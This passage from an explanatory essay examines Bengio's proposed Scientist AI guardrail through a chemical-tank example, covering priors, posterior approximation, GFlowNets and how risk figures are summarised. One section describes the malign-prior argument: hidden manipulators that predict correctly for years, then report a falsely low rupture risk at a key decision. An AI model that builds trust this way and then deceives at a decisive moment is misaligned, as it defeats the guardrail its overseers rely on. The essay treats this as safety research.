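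This is a serious criticism of any safety guarantee that rests on physics. In the same post, Bengio describes an approach favoured by his collaborator David Dalrymple, in which a neural network would construct a mathematical proof that no plausible theory gives the action a high probability of harm. Such a proof covers only the theories in its premises. If those theories all assume clean steel and a careful operator, the tank may still burst even though the proof is valid.

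A proof can cover a range of possibilities when the true values are unknown, such as every crack length up to some limit and every way the operator might set the valves. Sometimes physics provides a limit that holds whatever people do. A pump that can't deliver more than 8 bar won't burst a tank that can withstand 12, as long as nothing else, such as a fire, raises the pressure. This guarantee doesn't depend on the operator, but it does depend on the tank withstanding 12 bar today, which a hairline crack puts in doubt. The guarantee is useful because it moves the uncertainty into a premise that somebody can inspect, but that premise still needs a probability.

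### How much difference the prior makes

Suppose a second engineer thinks that the plant's records miss many gauge faults. She sets the priors at 0.86 for a sound weld, 0.09 for a crack and 0.05 for a faulty gauge, moving only 0.04 from the first to the last. After last night's drop the posteriors are 0.521, 0.327 and 0.152. The averaged risk is

0.521 × 0.001 + 0.327 × 0.2 + 0.152 × 0.9 ≈ 0.202

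or about double the original 0.103. The faulty gauge is so dangerous that a small change in its prior dominates the answer.

More data can settle such a disagreement only if the rival theories predict different data. The table shows how further evidence changes both sets of priors. The last row shows the result if a second gauge agrees with the first, which has a probability of 0.95 if the first gauge works and 0.02 if it is faulty.

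| Evidence | Averaged risk, faulty gauge prior 0.01 | Averaged risk, faulty gauge prior 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One drop | 0.103 | 0.202 |
| Two drops | 0.199 | 0.332 |
| Ten drops in a row | 0.212 | 0.258 |
| One drop, and a second gauge agrees | 0.076 | 0.081 |

The second drop increases the engineers' disagreement. It is strong evidence against a sound weld, whose probability they nearly agree on, but it barely separates the crack from the faulty gauge, since those two theories give drops probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Even after ten drops, a gap of 0.046 remains. One reading from another gauge reduces the disagreement far more, because it helps distinguish a crack from a faulty gauge.

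Rare harms are hard to assess because uneventful days provide so little evidence about them. For example, two theories about a tank that has passed every inspection might put the chance that an increase in pressure causes a rupture at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A hundred increases without a rupture would favour the second theory by a factor of only 2.7, and it would take about 700 to favour it by a factor of 1,000. If the chances were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, reaching a factor of 1,000 would take about 70,000 increases. A rupture would provide much more evidence, but the guardrail is there to prevent ruptures.

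Past data may not distinguish between theories about an action that nobody has tried. For example, one theory might be that a gauge is accurate only up to the highest pressure recorded so far, and another that it is also accurate above that. The ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value until someone exceeds the record.

Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't remove the difficulty, because it limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. Suppose the true theory gives a rupture a probability of 0.9, the average over theories gives it 0.001, and the tank ruptures. The average then loses log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001), or about 9.8 bits, more than the true theory. If the true theory has a 10-bit description, the guarantee allows one such error. A small prior on the true theory also loosens the bound on harm that Bengio and colleagues derive.

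### Priors taken from language models

A pretrained language model is a tempting source of priors because its training text contains a lot about how often welds crack and gauges fail. An engineer could ask it for the probability of each theory before showing it any readings, or start training the Bayesian system from the language model's weights.

A language model can also measure description length, because a model that gives a sentence probability q can be used as a code in which that sentence takes about −log₂ q bits. If the prior uses this code, theories stated in familiar words get short descriptions. But how often people write about an event doesn't always reflect how often it happens. For example, exploding tanks get more coverage than drifting gauges, even though drifting gauges are more common.

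A language model's training text may also already include the evidence. Suppose it included the plant's log of last night's drop, so that the priors the model supplies are really the posteriors of 0.604, 0.362 and 0.034. If the system then updates on the same drop, it counts the drop twice and reaches a risk of 0.199. Someone can check for this overlap when the evidence is a few gauge readings, but it is hard to see how anyone would when the training text and the evidence both include most of the internet.

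In *Better priors as a safety problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that fitting any neural network already brings in the wrong prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse. The short-term plan that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 would still build on existing language models. The long-term plan is to build a model from first principles, which fits the 2026 requirement that the system not start from a language model.

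That 2026 paper also lists a neutral prior and a neutral dataset among the key assumptions of its safety argument. Both should serve only to work out what is true, without favouring a theory because of what would happen once people used the answers. A plant manager who chooses a prior of 0.01 for the faulty gauge because 0.05 would halt production violates this condition, even if the records could support either figure. The paper doesn't cover deliberately engineered priors and datasets. Its theorem measures safety against the posterior, so it wouldn't reveal an honest mistake in the prior either.

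### Could a short theory contain manipulators?

A neutral prior is meant to keep people from steering the answers, but Christiano argued in 2016 that a preference for short programs might let in manipulators that nobody put there. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) works out the argument in detail. The argument is speculative and applies most directly to Solomonoff's prior, which ignores how long a program runs.

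The argument begins with the claim that a very short program can generate a whole universe with inhabitants. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, produces complicated patterns from a program of only a few dozen bytes. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes would specify a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, but this number is only a guess.

Next, some of these beings must want to influence other universes and see how to do it. They might reason that their universe is one of the short programs in somebody's prior, and that whatever they write at a certain spot in it counts as a prediction. They could simulate our world and write correct predictions for a long time, which would keep their program's posterior high, then write a false one when an important decision came up. In the tank example, such a program would predict the gauge readings correctly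 for years, then give a rupture a low probability on the day the agent asked to raise the pressure.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, lists the argument's demanding requirements for these beings. They would have to evolve fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment in their universe may take too many bits. They would also need enormous computing power and would have to care a great deal about places they could affect only through predictions. The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't strictly use it or simulate anyone who does. They might still reason about approximations, which are also all that anyone in our world could use.

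Much of the dispute is about the length of theories. Bengio and colleagues replied to Christiano in 2025 that hidden goals would make a theory longer, and that 10 extra bits of instructions would cut its prior by a factor of 1,024. This is a good argument against theories with a goal written into them, but Xu's manipulators arise when the program runs, much as people arose from physics, so their plans take up no space in the program. His argument therefore also casts doubt on the 2026 paper's premise that few models in a broad prior could support a complicated harmful plan, because most don't encode the necessary structure.

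The manipulators' program must also be about as short as an honest one that fits the data equally well. An honest program has to specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe to find the gauge. Xu estimates that the information surrounding an important decision comes to at least a million bytes, so the 1,000 bytes needed to specify another universe would add relatively little. If the manipulators care only about important decisions, their program can leave out part of the information needed to locate the gauge. Wyeth doubts that anyone can yet say whether this would save as many bytes as specifying their universe adds.

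Finally, the false prediction has to work. Each mistake lowers the program's weight, and the guarantee on total loss limits the damage such programs can do over time. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposed capping the length and running time of programs, which makes the scheme computable and keeps a similar guarantee. Another replied that a program with goals could wait any length of time before making its one false prediction.

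Averaging gives some protection here. A theory that falsely predicted no danger would need more than 90% of the posterior weight to lower the tank's estimated risk from 0.103 to 0.01. A theory that predicted certain disaster would need only 10% of the weight to raise the estimate to 0.193, so manipulators would find it easier to block a useful action than to let a harmful one through.

Bengio and colleagues return to the problem in 2026, arguing that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. They also argue that if a theory containing such agents became dominant, users could discover it by asking the system for its explanations. They add that such a theory would predict the harm its agents do, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This last point doesn't answer Xu's argument, because the manipulators Xu describes would have their program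 predict no harm.

Wyeth, who once rejected the argument, now finds no obvious logical flaw in it but guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. For any system that people could build, the best reason to agree with him is the amount of computation required. Predicting a gauge reading by simulating a universe, waiting for life to evolve there and letting it simulate the plant would take an enormous amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues made the related argument in 2025 that if a network with limited computing power did any hidden planning, its predictions elsewhere would be worse.

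## Computing the posterior when theories are too many to list

Limits on computing power make Xu's manipulators unlikely, but they also make it infeasible to apply Bayes' rule exactly to a system with more than a handful of variables. Multiplying one theory's prior by its likelihood is usually easy, but the rule then divides that product by the sum of the products for every theory, which is hard to compute when there are too many theories to list. The tank example had only three products to add, and their sum was 0.149. In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues say that a machine could in principle estimate their risk bounds, given enough computing power to approximate the posterior. Approximating it with the computing power available is most of the engineering problem.

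### Counting causal graphs

Suppose a theory is only a diagram of what causes what, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. Two variables, such as pressure and vibration, can have no arrow between them or one arrow in either direction, so there are three possible diagrams. Three variables form three pairs with three options each, which makes 27 combinations. Two of these are loops, so 25 diagrams remain.

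| Variables | Possible causal graphs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 7 | about 1.1 billion |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10^18 |
| 20 | about 2.3 × 10^72 |

A computer that checked a billion graphs a second would need about 132 years to check every possible graph of ten variables. For twenty variables, it would need far longer than the age of the universe. A chemical plant has far more than twenty valves and sensors. A graph isn't even a complete theory, since it doesn't give the strength of each influence.

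The hidden variables of the Scientist AI are statements in ordinary language, which makes the theories even harder to list. Three hundred statements that can each be true or false have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Approximation is possible because the total cancels out in the ratio of two theories' posteriors. The crack's posterior is 0.054 ÷ 0.090 = 0.6 times that of the sound weld, whatever other theories exist.

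### A random walk through the theories

Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that physicists introduced in the 1950s, uses these ratios to explore the theories by a random walk. At each step the program proposes a small change to its current theory and compares the two products of prior and likelihood. It moves to the new theory if the new product is larger, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. From the sound weld, it would accept a move to the crack 60% of the time and to the faulty gauge 5.6% of the time, and it would always accept a move back.

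If the walk can reach every theory and proposes each change as often as its reverse, the share of time it spends at each theory approaches that theory's posterior. But this may take far too long. The faulty-gauge theory has two parts, that the gauge reads low and that the true pressure is high. A program that changes one part at a time must pass through a theory with only one part, which would predict readings quite different from the actual ones. If that intermediate theory's prior times its likelihood is a millionth of the sound-weld theory's, the program accepts the move about once in a million proposals, so a run of 100,000 steps would most likely never make it.

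The program would then report posteriors of 0.625 for the sound weld and 0.375 for the crack, and a risk of 0.076 instead of the correct average of 0.103. Engineers would get the same figures if they gave the faulty gauge a prior of zero, but here nobody decided to exclude that theory.

The standard error, the usual check on precision, makes the stuck run look more precise than the correct one. For 10,000 independent draws from all three theories, the standard error of the risk is about 0.0018. If the draws include only the sound weld and the crack, the estimated error falls to about 0.001, because the theory with the most extreme risk is missing. Statisticians often catch this problem by starting several walks from different places, but the walks can agree without having found every plausible theory.

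Even perfect draws from the posterior can miss a theory by chance. Twenty draws have about an even chance of never including the faulty-gauge theory. For a theory with a posterior of one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing it at least once.

The effect of missing a rare theory depends on how the guardrail uses the theories. If the rare theory gives a 0.9 probability of harm, leaving it out lowers the average risk across theories by only about 0.00009. A guardrail that relies on the most alarming theory still plausible could get a very different answer, so it needs to search specifically for such theories when the agent proposes an action.

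### A simpler stand-in for the posterior

A variational method replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, and adjusts q until the two are as close as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ q(τ) × log₂[q(τ) ÷ P(τ | D)]

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Each term is weighted by q, so a theory to which q gives no weight adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is.

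Suppose q can include only two theories. Dropping the faulty gauge gives a divergence of 0.05 bits, against 0.65 for dropping the crack and 1.34 for dropping the sound weld. The method therefore drops the faulty gauge, and the risk is 0.076 again. The faulty gauge is the most dangerous theory, but the divergence depends only on probability, not on harm. In the simplest case that Bengio and colleagues mention in the oracle paper, q keeps only the peak of the posterior, which gives the best-theory system again, with its risk of 0.001.

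Weighting the terms by the posterior instead would make the penalty for omitting a plausible theory infinite. But calculating that penalty generally requires draws from the posterior, and the method was supposed to replace those draws.

Both approaches usually have to start again when the data change, and a guardrail may have only a moment to evaluate a proposed action. Amortised inference does most of the computation during training. Engineers train a neural network on many cases, and it then produces an approximate posterior, or samples from one, in a single fast calculation. But the accuracy of its answer in a new case depends on how well it generalises. A network trained on plants where the gauges nearly always worked may assign almost no probability to a faulty gauge at a plant where gauges often fail, even if the new readings point to one.

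### Building a theory step by step

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are a form of amortised inference that Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds a theory one piece at a time, choosing each piece at random with learned probabilities. Training makes the chance of building a theory proportional to R, which here is the theory's prior times its likelihood. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead teach the network to build the theory with the highest R every time, which for the tank would be the sound weld.

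Each theory of the tank is a list of defects. The network starts with an empty list, which stands for a sound weld and a working gauge. It can add a crack, add a gauge fault, or stop. This allows a fourth theory with both defects. Suppose its prior times likelihood is 0.001, which brings the total to 0.150. The priors now add up to slightly more than one, but this doesn't affect the posterior, which depends only on the ratios of the products.

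One widely used training objective is trajectory balance, from a 2022 paper by Nikolay Malkin, later a co-author of the oracle paper, and colleagues. For each path from the empty list to a finished theory,

loss = (log[(Z × F) ÷ (R × B)])²

Z is the network's learned estimate of the total of R over all theories. F is the probability that the network takes this path, found by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. B is the probability of retracing the path backwards from the finished theory, and it is needed because the network can often build the same theory in more than one order. Two paths lead to the theory with both defects, so each can have a B of one half. The other theories have one path each, with a B of one.

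Before training, suppose the network chooses equally among the options at each step, and that Z is already 0.150. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Path | Z × F before training | R × B | Loss before training | F after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.35 | 0.600 |
| Add crack, stop | 0.025 | 0.054 | 0.59 | 0.360 |
| Add gauge fault, stop | 0.025 | 0.005 | 2.59 | 0.033 |
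| Add crack, then gauge fault | 0.025 | 0.0005 | 15.3 | 0.003 |
| Add gauge fault, then crack | 0.025 | 0.0005 | 15.3 | 0.003 |

Training changes the step probabilities and Z to reduce the loss. If the loss reaches zero on every path, then Z × F = R × B for each path. The values of B for the paths that lead to one theory add up to one, so adding up the equation over those paths shows that Z times the chance of building that theory equals R. Adding up over all the theories then shows that Z is the total of R. The network has then learned the denominator of Bayes' rule without a list of all the theories.

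The proof requires zero loss on every path, but training covers only the paths that are tried. Suppose the network has learned to stop at once with probability 0.625 and to build the crack alone with probability 0.375, and that its Z is 0.144. Then 0.144 × 0.625 = 0.090 and 0.144 × 0.375 = 0.054, so both paths have zero loss. If the network almost never adds a gauge fault, its training record looks perfect, but its risk estimate is 0.076.

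Engineers can reduce this danger by making some of the choices at random during training. A single attempt at the gauge fault would then produce a huge loss and a strong correction. This works for short lists, but a program picking at random among ten options has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of making twelve particular choices in a row. What the network learns about one theory can carry over to others that share its pieces, which is the main reason to hope for better than blind search. The objective also works on paths from any source, so engineers can train the network on the steps that lead to a dangerous theory, but only if someone has already thought of that theory.

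### From causal graphs to language models

Tristan Deleu and colleagues applied the method to causal graphs in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022). Their network adds one arrow at a time and cannot add an arrow that would close a loop. They used a related objective that compares neighbouring graphs, so training doesn't require a complete path.

With five variables, the researchers could list all 29,281 graphs and calculate the exact posterior. The network's probabilities for individual arrows agreed closely with it. The researchers also tested the method on simulated data with 20 variables and 100 observations, where it compared favourably with random-walk and variational methods. They could not calculate the exact posterior at that size, so they measured how close the sampled graphs were to the graph that generated the data. A method can do well on that measure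 and still miss other graphs that the data support. The five-variable test is therefore more informative for a guardrail, even though no approximation is needed at that size.

Edward Hu and colleagues moved from graphs to text in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024). They used GFlowNet objectives to fine-tune language models to sample hidden pieces of text, such as the reasoning that connects a question to its answer, from the posterior implied by the original model's probabilities. As a simple test, they prompted a model for random whole numbers between 0 and 100. The original model produced some numbers far more often than others, and a standard reinforcement learning method left the distribution uneven. GFlowNet training made it almost uniform.

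In a harder test, the model classified sentences as subjective or objective with only ten labelled examples. It learned to sample a reason before each answer, and with some ordinary fine-tuning added, its accuracy was 10.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning alone. It also did much better than the alternatives on arithmetic, but its accuracy fell on problems longer than those in training. These results show that the objective can work with a model of several billion weights, but the sampled reasons may still be false, because the posterior they came from belongs to a model trained to imitate text.

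Two papers from 2025 used the approach to train newer language models to reason. *FlowRL*, by Xuekai Zhu and colleagues, reported average gains on mathematics benchmarks of 10.0% over one standard reinforcement learning method and 5.1% over another. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, sped up training by letting some machines generate text while others learned from it. Both suggest that the mathematics of GFlowNets can scale. But R in this work is a reward for good answers, so the results give little evidence about whether a network can cover the plausible theories of a chemical plant.

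### The Predictor and the Explainer

By October 2025 the plan for the Scientist AI was to combine quick answers with slower reasoning. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025) described hidden variables written as sentences, causal mechanisms written as computer code, and a neural network that generates both. In their 2026 paper on honesty, Bengio and colleagues develop this into a design with two trained parts and cite the work of Deleu, Hu and their colleagues as forerunners. They require only a training objective that is zero when the system's answers equal the posterior on every question in a fixed set, and positive otherwise, so the design doesn't have to use GFlowNets.

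The Predictor, the network that gives the probabilities, keeps no memory of earlier questions. The simplest way to use it is to take its direct answer, which the paper compares to fast, intuitive thinking. This answer may be incoherent or unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

The slower way starts with hidden statements from the Explainer. For the tank, these might be "the weld has a hairline crack" and "the gauge is faulty". The Predictor gives the probability that each is true, and the system draws truth values at random from those probabilities. It then uses the Predictor to get the probability of a rupture given those values, repeats the procedure many times, and averages the results. The Explainer can also propose an order for the statements, so that the Predictor bases the probability of a faulty gauge on the value already drawn for the weld.

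Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a way to save computation, not a separate source of truth. In their example, a network may give an uncertain answer about whether a conjecture follows from some axioms, but a much more confident one after checking a good proof sketch step by step. The system can show the user the same sketch to explain its answer.

If the Predictor were perfect, the choice of hidden statements wouldn't change the answer. Suppose the Explainer proposes only the crack. The exact risk is 0.2 with a crack and 0.048 without one, because "no crack" still includes the chance of a faulty gauge. Weighting these by 0.362 and 0.638 gives 0.103, as before. A real Predictor might fail to account for the gauge when there is no crack, and output 0.001. The average would then be 0.073. A good Explainer makes this error less likely by including the gauge in the question, but if it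 never does, averaging over more samples won't correct the error.

Training is meant to expose some of these gaps. The objective penalises inconsistent sets of answers, so a direct answer of 0.103 alongside an explained answer of 0.073 would count as an error. If neither answer accounts for the gauge, the two agree, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The error would still raise the loss, because only the posterior has zero loss, but training would have to correct it through other questions.

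### What the accuracy claims assume

The paper's main claim about accuracy is that the Predictor's share of overconfident answers falls towards zero as training continues. Bengio and colleagues prove this for any choice of the margin that defines overconfidence. With a margin of 0.02, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below 0.01 when the exact posterior is above 0.02, or a probability above 0.99 when the exact posterior is below 0.98. An answer of 0.005 about the tank would be a failure, because the exact posterior is 0.103.

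The proof is only a few lines long because it relies almost entirely on one assumption. The paper assumes that, for any fixed gap size, the share of questions with a larger gap between the Predictor and the posterior goes to zero as training continues. Every failure involves a gap of more than 0.01, so failures also become rare. The argument is valid, but it gives no independent reason to expect a large network to converge, and neither the assumption nor the proof establishes how much computation a given level of accuracy requires.

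The claim also concerns the share of questions that users are likely to ask. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a year and only one of them endangers the tank. A Predictor that failed only on that action would have a failure rate of one in 10,000. Rare questions may be the ones that matter for a guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can still get overconfident answers. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when tested under new conditions.

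A further claim is that a guardrail can use imperfect answers if their error is bounded. Suppose the guardrail's threshold is 0.05, and the Predictor is never more than 0.02 from the posterior on questions of this kind. An answer below 0.03 then guarantees that the posterior is below 0.05. This argument is useful if the 0.02 is known, but the paper leaves it to future work to quantify the uncertainty from limited computing. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would also estimate how reliable its own answers are and that he has a recipe for training it to do so, though his mathematical guarantees don't depend on it.

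The paper explicitly labels convergence to the posterior and adequate understanding of language as assumptions, and uses "proposition" for results that follow by deduction.

### More computing or more data

A system's answer can be wrong because it calculated badly or because it had too little data. Suppose the gauge is faulty, so the true probability of harm is 0.9. The exact posterior, given one night's drop, gives only 0.103 because the data is so limited. A partly trained Predictor outputs 0.04, and its further error comes from calculating the posterior badly.

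More computation can close the gap between 0.04 and 0.103. The engineers could train the network for longer, use a larger one, or average over more hidden statements, though averaging takes a hundred times as many draws to cut the sampling error by a factor of ten. More computation won't move the answer from 0.103 to 0.9, because the data don't contain the information needed for that.

A new measurement could change the exact risk. If a portable gauge disagrees with the fixed one, and such a disagreement is 100 times more likely when the fixed gauge is faulty, that one reading raises the exact risk to 0.716. To compute the new answer, the system can take the reading as part of the question's context, which is quick, or the engineers can add it to the data and retrain the system. If similar readings were rare in training, the Predictor may handle this one badly, so better data can bring back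 some of the error that earlier computation had removed.

A system's probabilities can be off because it lacks computing time or because it lacks data, and some questions involve only one of these errors. The trillionth digit of pi is fixed by mathematics, so a system that gives each possible digit a probability of 0.1 lacks only computing time. A system that is unsure about the state of a weld nobody has scanned lacks data. Both kinds of error can produce the same probability, so an operator can't tell from that number alone whether to buy processors or an ultrasound scanner.

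One way to separate uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to limited computing is to ask the system about the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that a statement such as "the posterior probability of a rupture is below 0.05" is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, so any uncertainty in the system's answer comes from limited computing. If the system gives a probability near 1 that the posterior lies between 0.09 and 0.11, more computing would add little, and the operator should get the scanner to collect more data. This test works only if the network accurately estimates its own uncertainty about the posterior, which nobody has yet shown for this design.

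The paper's guarantees concern the gap between the Predictor and the posterior, which more computation can close. The data stay fixed throughout a training run, so the posterior does too. If the goal is to match that posterior, the system's future performance depends on how well engineers can optimise it. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

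### How much of it exists

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in spring 2026, the host asked whether LawZero could soon train a rough early version, like the first GPT model of 2018. Bengio said this was exactly the plan. He described it as an engineering programme for the coming year or two that needed more computing power and engineers.

Bengio outlined two kinds of experiment. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with open models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune an existing language model, preferably one that hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, and track whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues. The fine-tuned model would be more capable and much cheaper than a large model built from scratch, but it would lose the mathematical guarantees. Bengio thinks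 it would probably be safe anyway.

LawZero had already had trouble measuring capability. Bengio said that most open models score lower on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their makers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training therefore wouldn't show that the new objective had made a model less capable.

He expects a guardrail to need less computing power than a general system, because it specialises in predicting harm. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and he hopes smaller demonstrations will persuade companies or governments to pay for it.

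The paper on honesty, which followed in July, contains no experiments. The accompanying press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the work as a mathematical framework. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero had not yet published large-scale results from a Scientist AI, so the best evidence that such a system could approximate a posterior over theories still came from much smaller problems, such as the five-variable graphs of 2022.

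## Average risk, worst-case risk and ranges of risk

Even an exact posterior doesn't determine which number the system should give a guardrail. After one night's drop, the risk of raising the pressure is 0.001, 0.2 and 0.9 under the three theories of the tank, which have posteriors of 0.604, 0.362 and 0.034 respectively. The system could summarise these risks in several ways.

| Report | After one drop | After two drops |
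|---|---|---|
| Risk under the most probable theory | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Average over the theories | 0.103 | 0.199 |
| Risk under the most alarming theory | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Range across the theories | 0.001 to 0.9 | 0.001 to 0.9 |

The worst case and the range stay the same after the second drop because they don't depend on the posterior weights. The average uses all the weights, but it doesn't show how far apart the theories are.

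### The case for the average

The argument for the average comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. A person gives each outcome a number for how good it is, weights these numbers by probability, and takes the action with the highest total. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives the example of a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 otherwise. The bet is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = $6.80 to someone who thinks rain has a 20% chance.

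For the tank, the argument needs four premises:

- The posterior weights are the chooser's actual degrees of belief in the theories.
- A chooser who was sure of one theory would believe in harm to exactly the degree that theory states.
- The value of the outcome depends on whether the tank ruptures, and not on which theory is true.
- The chooser should maximise expected utility.

The premises about belief imply that the chooser's degree of belief in a rupture is 0.103. Now suppose that raising the pressure without a rupture is worth 1 unit, a rupture costs 15, and leaving the pressure alone is worth nothing. If the probability of a rupture is p, raising the pressure is worth

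(1 − p) − 15p = 1 − 16p

This comes to 0.984 if the weld is sound, −2.2 if it has a crack and −13.4 if the gauge is faulty. The weighted average is −0.65, and putting the averaged risk, 0.103, into the formula gives the same result. The two always agree because the formula is linear in p. So for a single choice, the chooser needs to know only the theories' averaged risk.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise about degrees of belief is doubtful when the prior is partly a guess. The second engineer's slightly different prior doubled the average. Someone who can't choose between the two engineers' priors may not have degrees of belief that match either posterior.

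### When the right member is outvoted

Bengio and colleagues want a measure of risk other than the average. They compare the theories to a committee of wise members, one of whom has the true theory, though we don't know which. Suppose there are ten equally weighted members, and nine put the risk of an action at 0.001 while one puts it at 0.9. The average is 0.091, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action. If the tenth member is right, the true risk is about ten times the reported one.

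If the true theory is among those considered, the highest risk estimate from any of them is at least as high as the true theory's. So if the highest estimate is below the threshold, the risk under the true theory is too, however much the estimates differ.

The two sides disagree about whether a risk figure should express the system's belief or hold under whichever theory is true. Suppose 1,000 tanks all showed last night's drop, and the plant's records give the right priors. About 604 have sound welds, 362 have cracks and 34 have faulty gauges. Raising the pressure in all of them would rupture about 103, so 0.103 is an accurate forecast of the group's rupture rate, and 0.9 is far too high. But no individual tank has a risk of 0.103. The risk is higher in 396 of them, so the system itself assigns a probability of about 40% to its average understating the risk under the true theory.

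A defender of the average can reply that "the risk under the true theory" depends on how finely someone divides the theories. Splitting the crack theory into a short crack and a long one left the average unchanged. If the gauge were known to be working, the same split would raise the worst case from 0.2 to 0.35, the risk with a long crack, even though nobody had learned anything about the tank. Under theories detailed enough to include every flaw in the steel, the risk would be nearly 0 or nearly 1, and almost any action would have a risk near 1 under at least one theory.

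This is a weakness of worst-case risk. It is less severe if a theory counts only when it has a minimum share of the posterior, because splitting a theory also splits its weight. Bengio and colleagues add such a requirement, on the grounds that some theories are more plausible than others.

### Risks that add up

An average for one action doesn't determine the risk of a series. If every theory gives each action a 0.1 probability of harm, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one harm in 25 actions is

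1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

Bengio and colleagues give this calculation to explain a result from their simulations, in which an agent could take up to 25 actions per run. With a threshold of 0.1, even a guardrail that used the true theory let the agent blow itself up in a large share of runs.

Now suppose that under one theory, with a weight of 0.1, every action is certain to do harm, and under the other theories harm is impossible. The average probability of harm from one action is still 0.1. The probability of harm over 25 actions is also 0.1, because the first action reveals whether the harmful theory is true.

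The tank lies between these cases. If its condition doesn't change and each theory treats the attempts as independent, the probability of a rupture at some point in n attempts is

1 − Σ P(τ | D) × (1 − p_τ)ⁿ

where p_τ is the risk of one attempt under theory τ. For 25 attempts this gives 0.41. An engineer who had kept only the 0.103, and treated the attempts as independent, would have calculated 0.93.

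The same shortcut can also make a danger look too small. Suppose a plant has a relief valve and an alarm, and two theories of its maintenance are equally likely. Under both theories the devices fail independently, but each device's failure probability is 1/3 under one theory and 2/3 under the other (numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). Each device fails with probability 1/2 on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 1/4 chance that both fail. The correct figure is the average of 1/9 and 4/9, which is 5/18, or about 0.28. It is higher because poor maintenance would affect both devices, so the failure of one is evidence that the other will fail.

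In these examples, the system gets the right answer if it averages over the theories once for the whole question, such as whether the tank ruptures at any point this month. The error comes from averaging separately for each action or device and then multiplying the averages. A guardrail that receives one number per action cannot avoid this error.

### Which measurement is worth making

A measurement is worth making only if the theories disagree, and expected utility can measure its value. With the values above, the best choice on the present evidence is to leave the pressure alone, which has an expected utility of 0. With a perfect test of the tank's condition, the agent could raise the pressure only if the weld is sound, for an expected utility of 0.604 × 0.984 = 0.594 units.

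Real tests only partly distinguish the theories. Suppose an ultrasound scan always detects a crack but gives no information about the gauge. Suppose also that a second gauge, as accurate as the one in the engineers' example, can reveal a faulty gauge but not a crack. Raising the pressure is worthwhile when the risk is below 1/16, or 0.0625.

| Measurement | Risk after a reassuring result | Value of the measurement |
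|---|---|---|
| Second gauge | 0.076 | 0 |
| Ultrasound scan | 0.048 | 0.145 |
| Both | 0.002 | 0.556 |

A reading from the second gauge was the best way to reconcile two engineers with different priors, but here it is useless by itself, because the agent would leave the pressure alone whatever the reading was. Even if the gauges agreed, the chance of a crack would keep the risk too high. Once a scan has ruled out a crack, the second gauge becomes very useful. The figure of 0.103 alone isn't enough to work out that the gauge's usefulness depends on the scan.

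### More than one prior

So far the weights have come from a single prior. Imprecise probability instead represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this set as a committee too, but each member here is a complete state of opinion with its own prior over the theories. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any member assigns it, and its upper probability is the largest. Each member updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule.

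Suppose the set contains both engineers' priors and every prior between them, so the prior for a faulty gauge runs from 0.01 to 0.05. After one drop, the lower probability of a rupture is 0.103 and the upper is 0.202. If the set instead contains every possible prior over the three theories, the probabilities run from 0.001 to 0.9. The range across the theories is therefore the result of making no judgment about which theory is more likely.

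The main reason to use a set of probabilities is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin that has landed heads in half of a hundred tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed may both get a probability of 0.5. Elga, who defends single numbers, gives an example in which not even symmetry suggests a probability. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see how the evidence could make 54% the right probability that the next object is toothpaste, rather than 18% or 91%.

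Defenders of a single prior reply that the coins differ in how their probabilities respond to evidence. One more head hardly changes the probability for the well-tested coin but changes it a good deal for the other. A system with weighted theories already records this, so it doesn't need a set of priors for that purpose. But its expected utilities still give no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin, which many people prefer.

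### Ellsberg's urn

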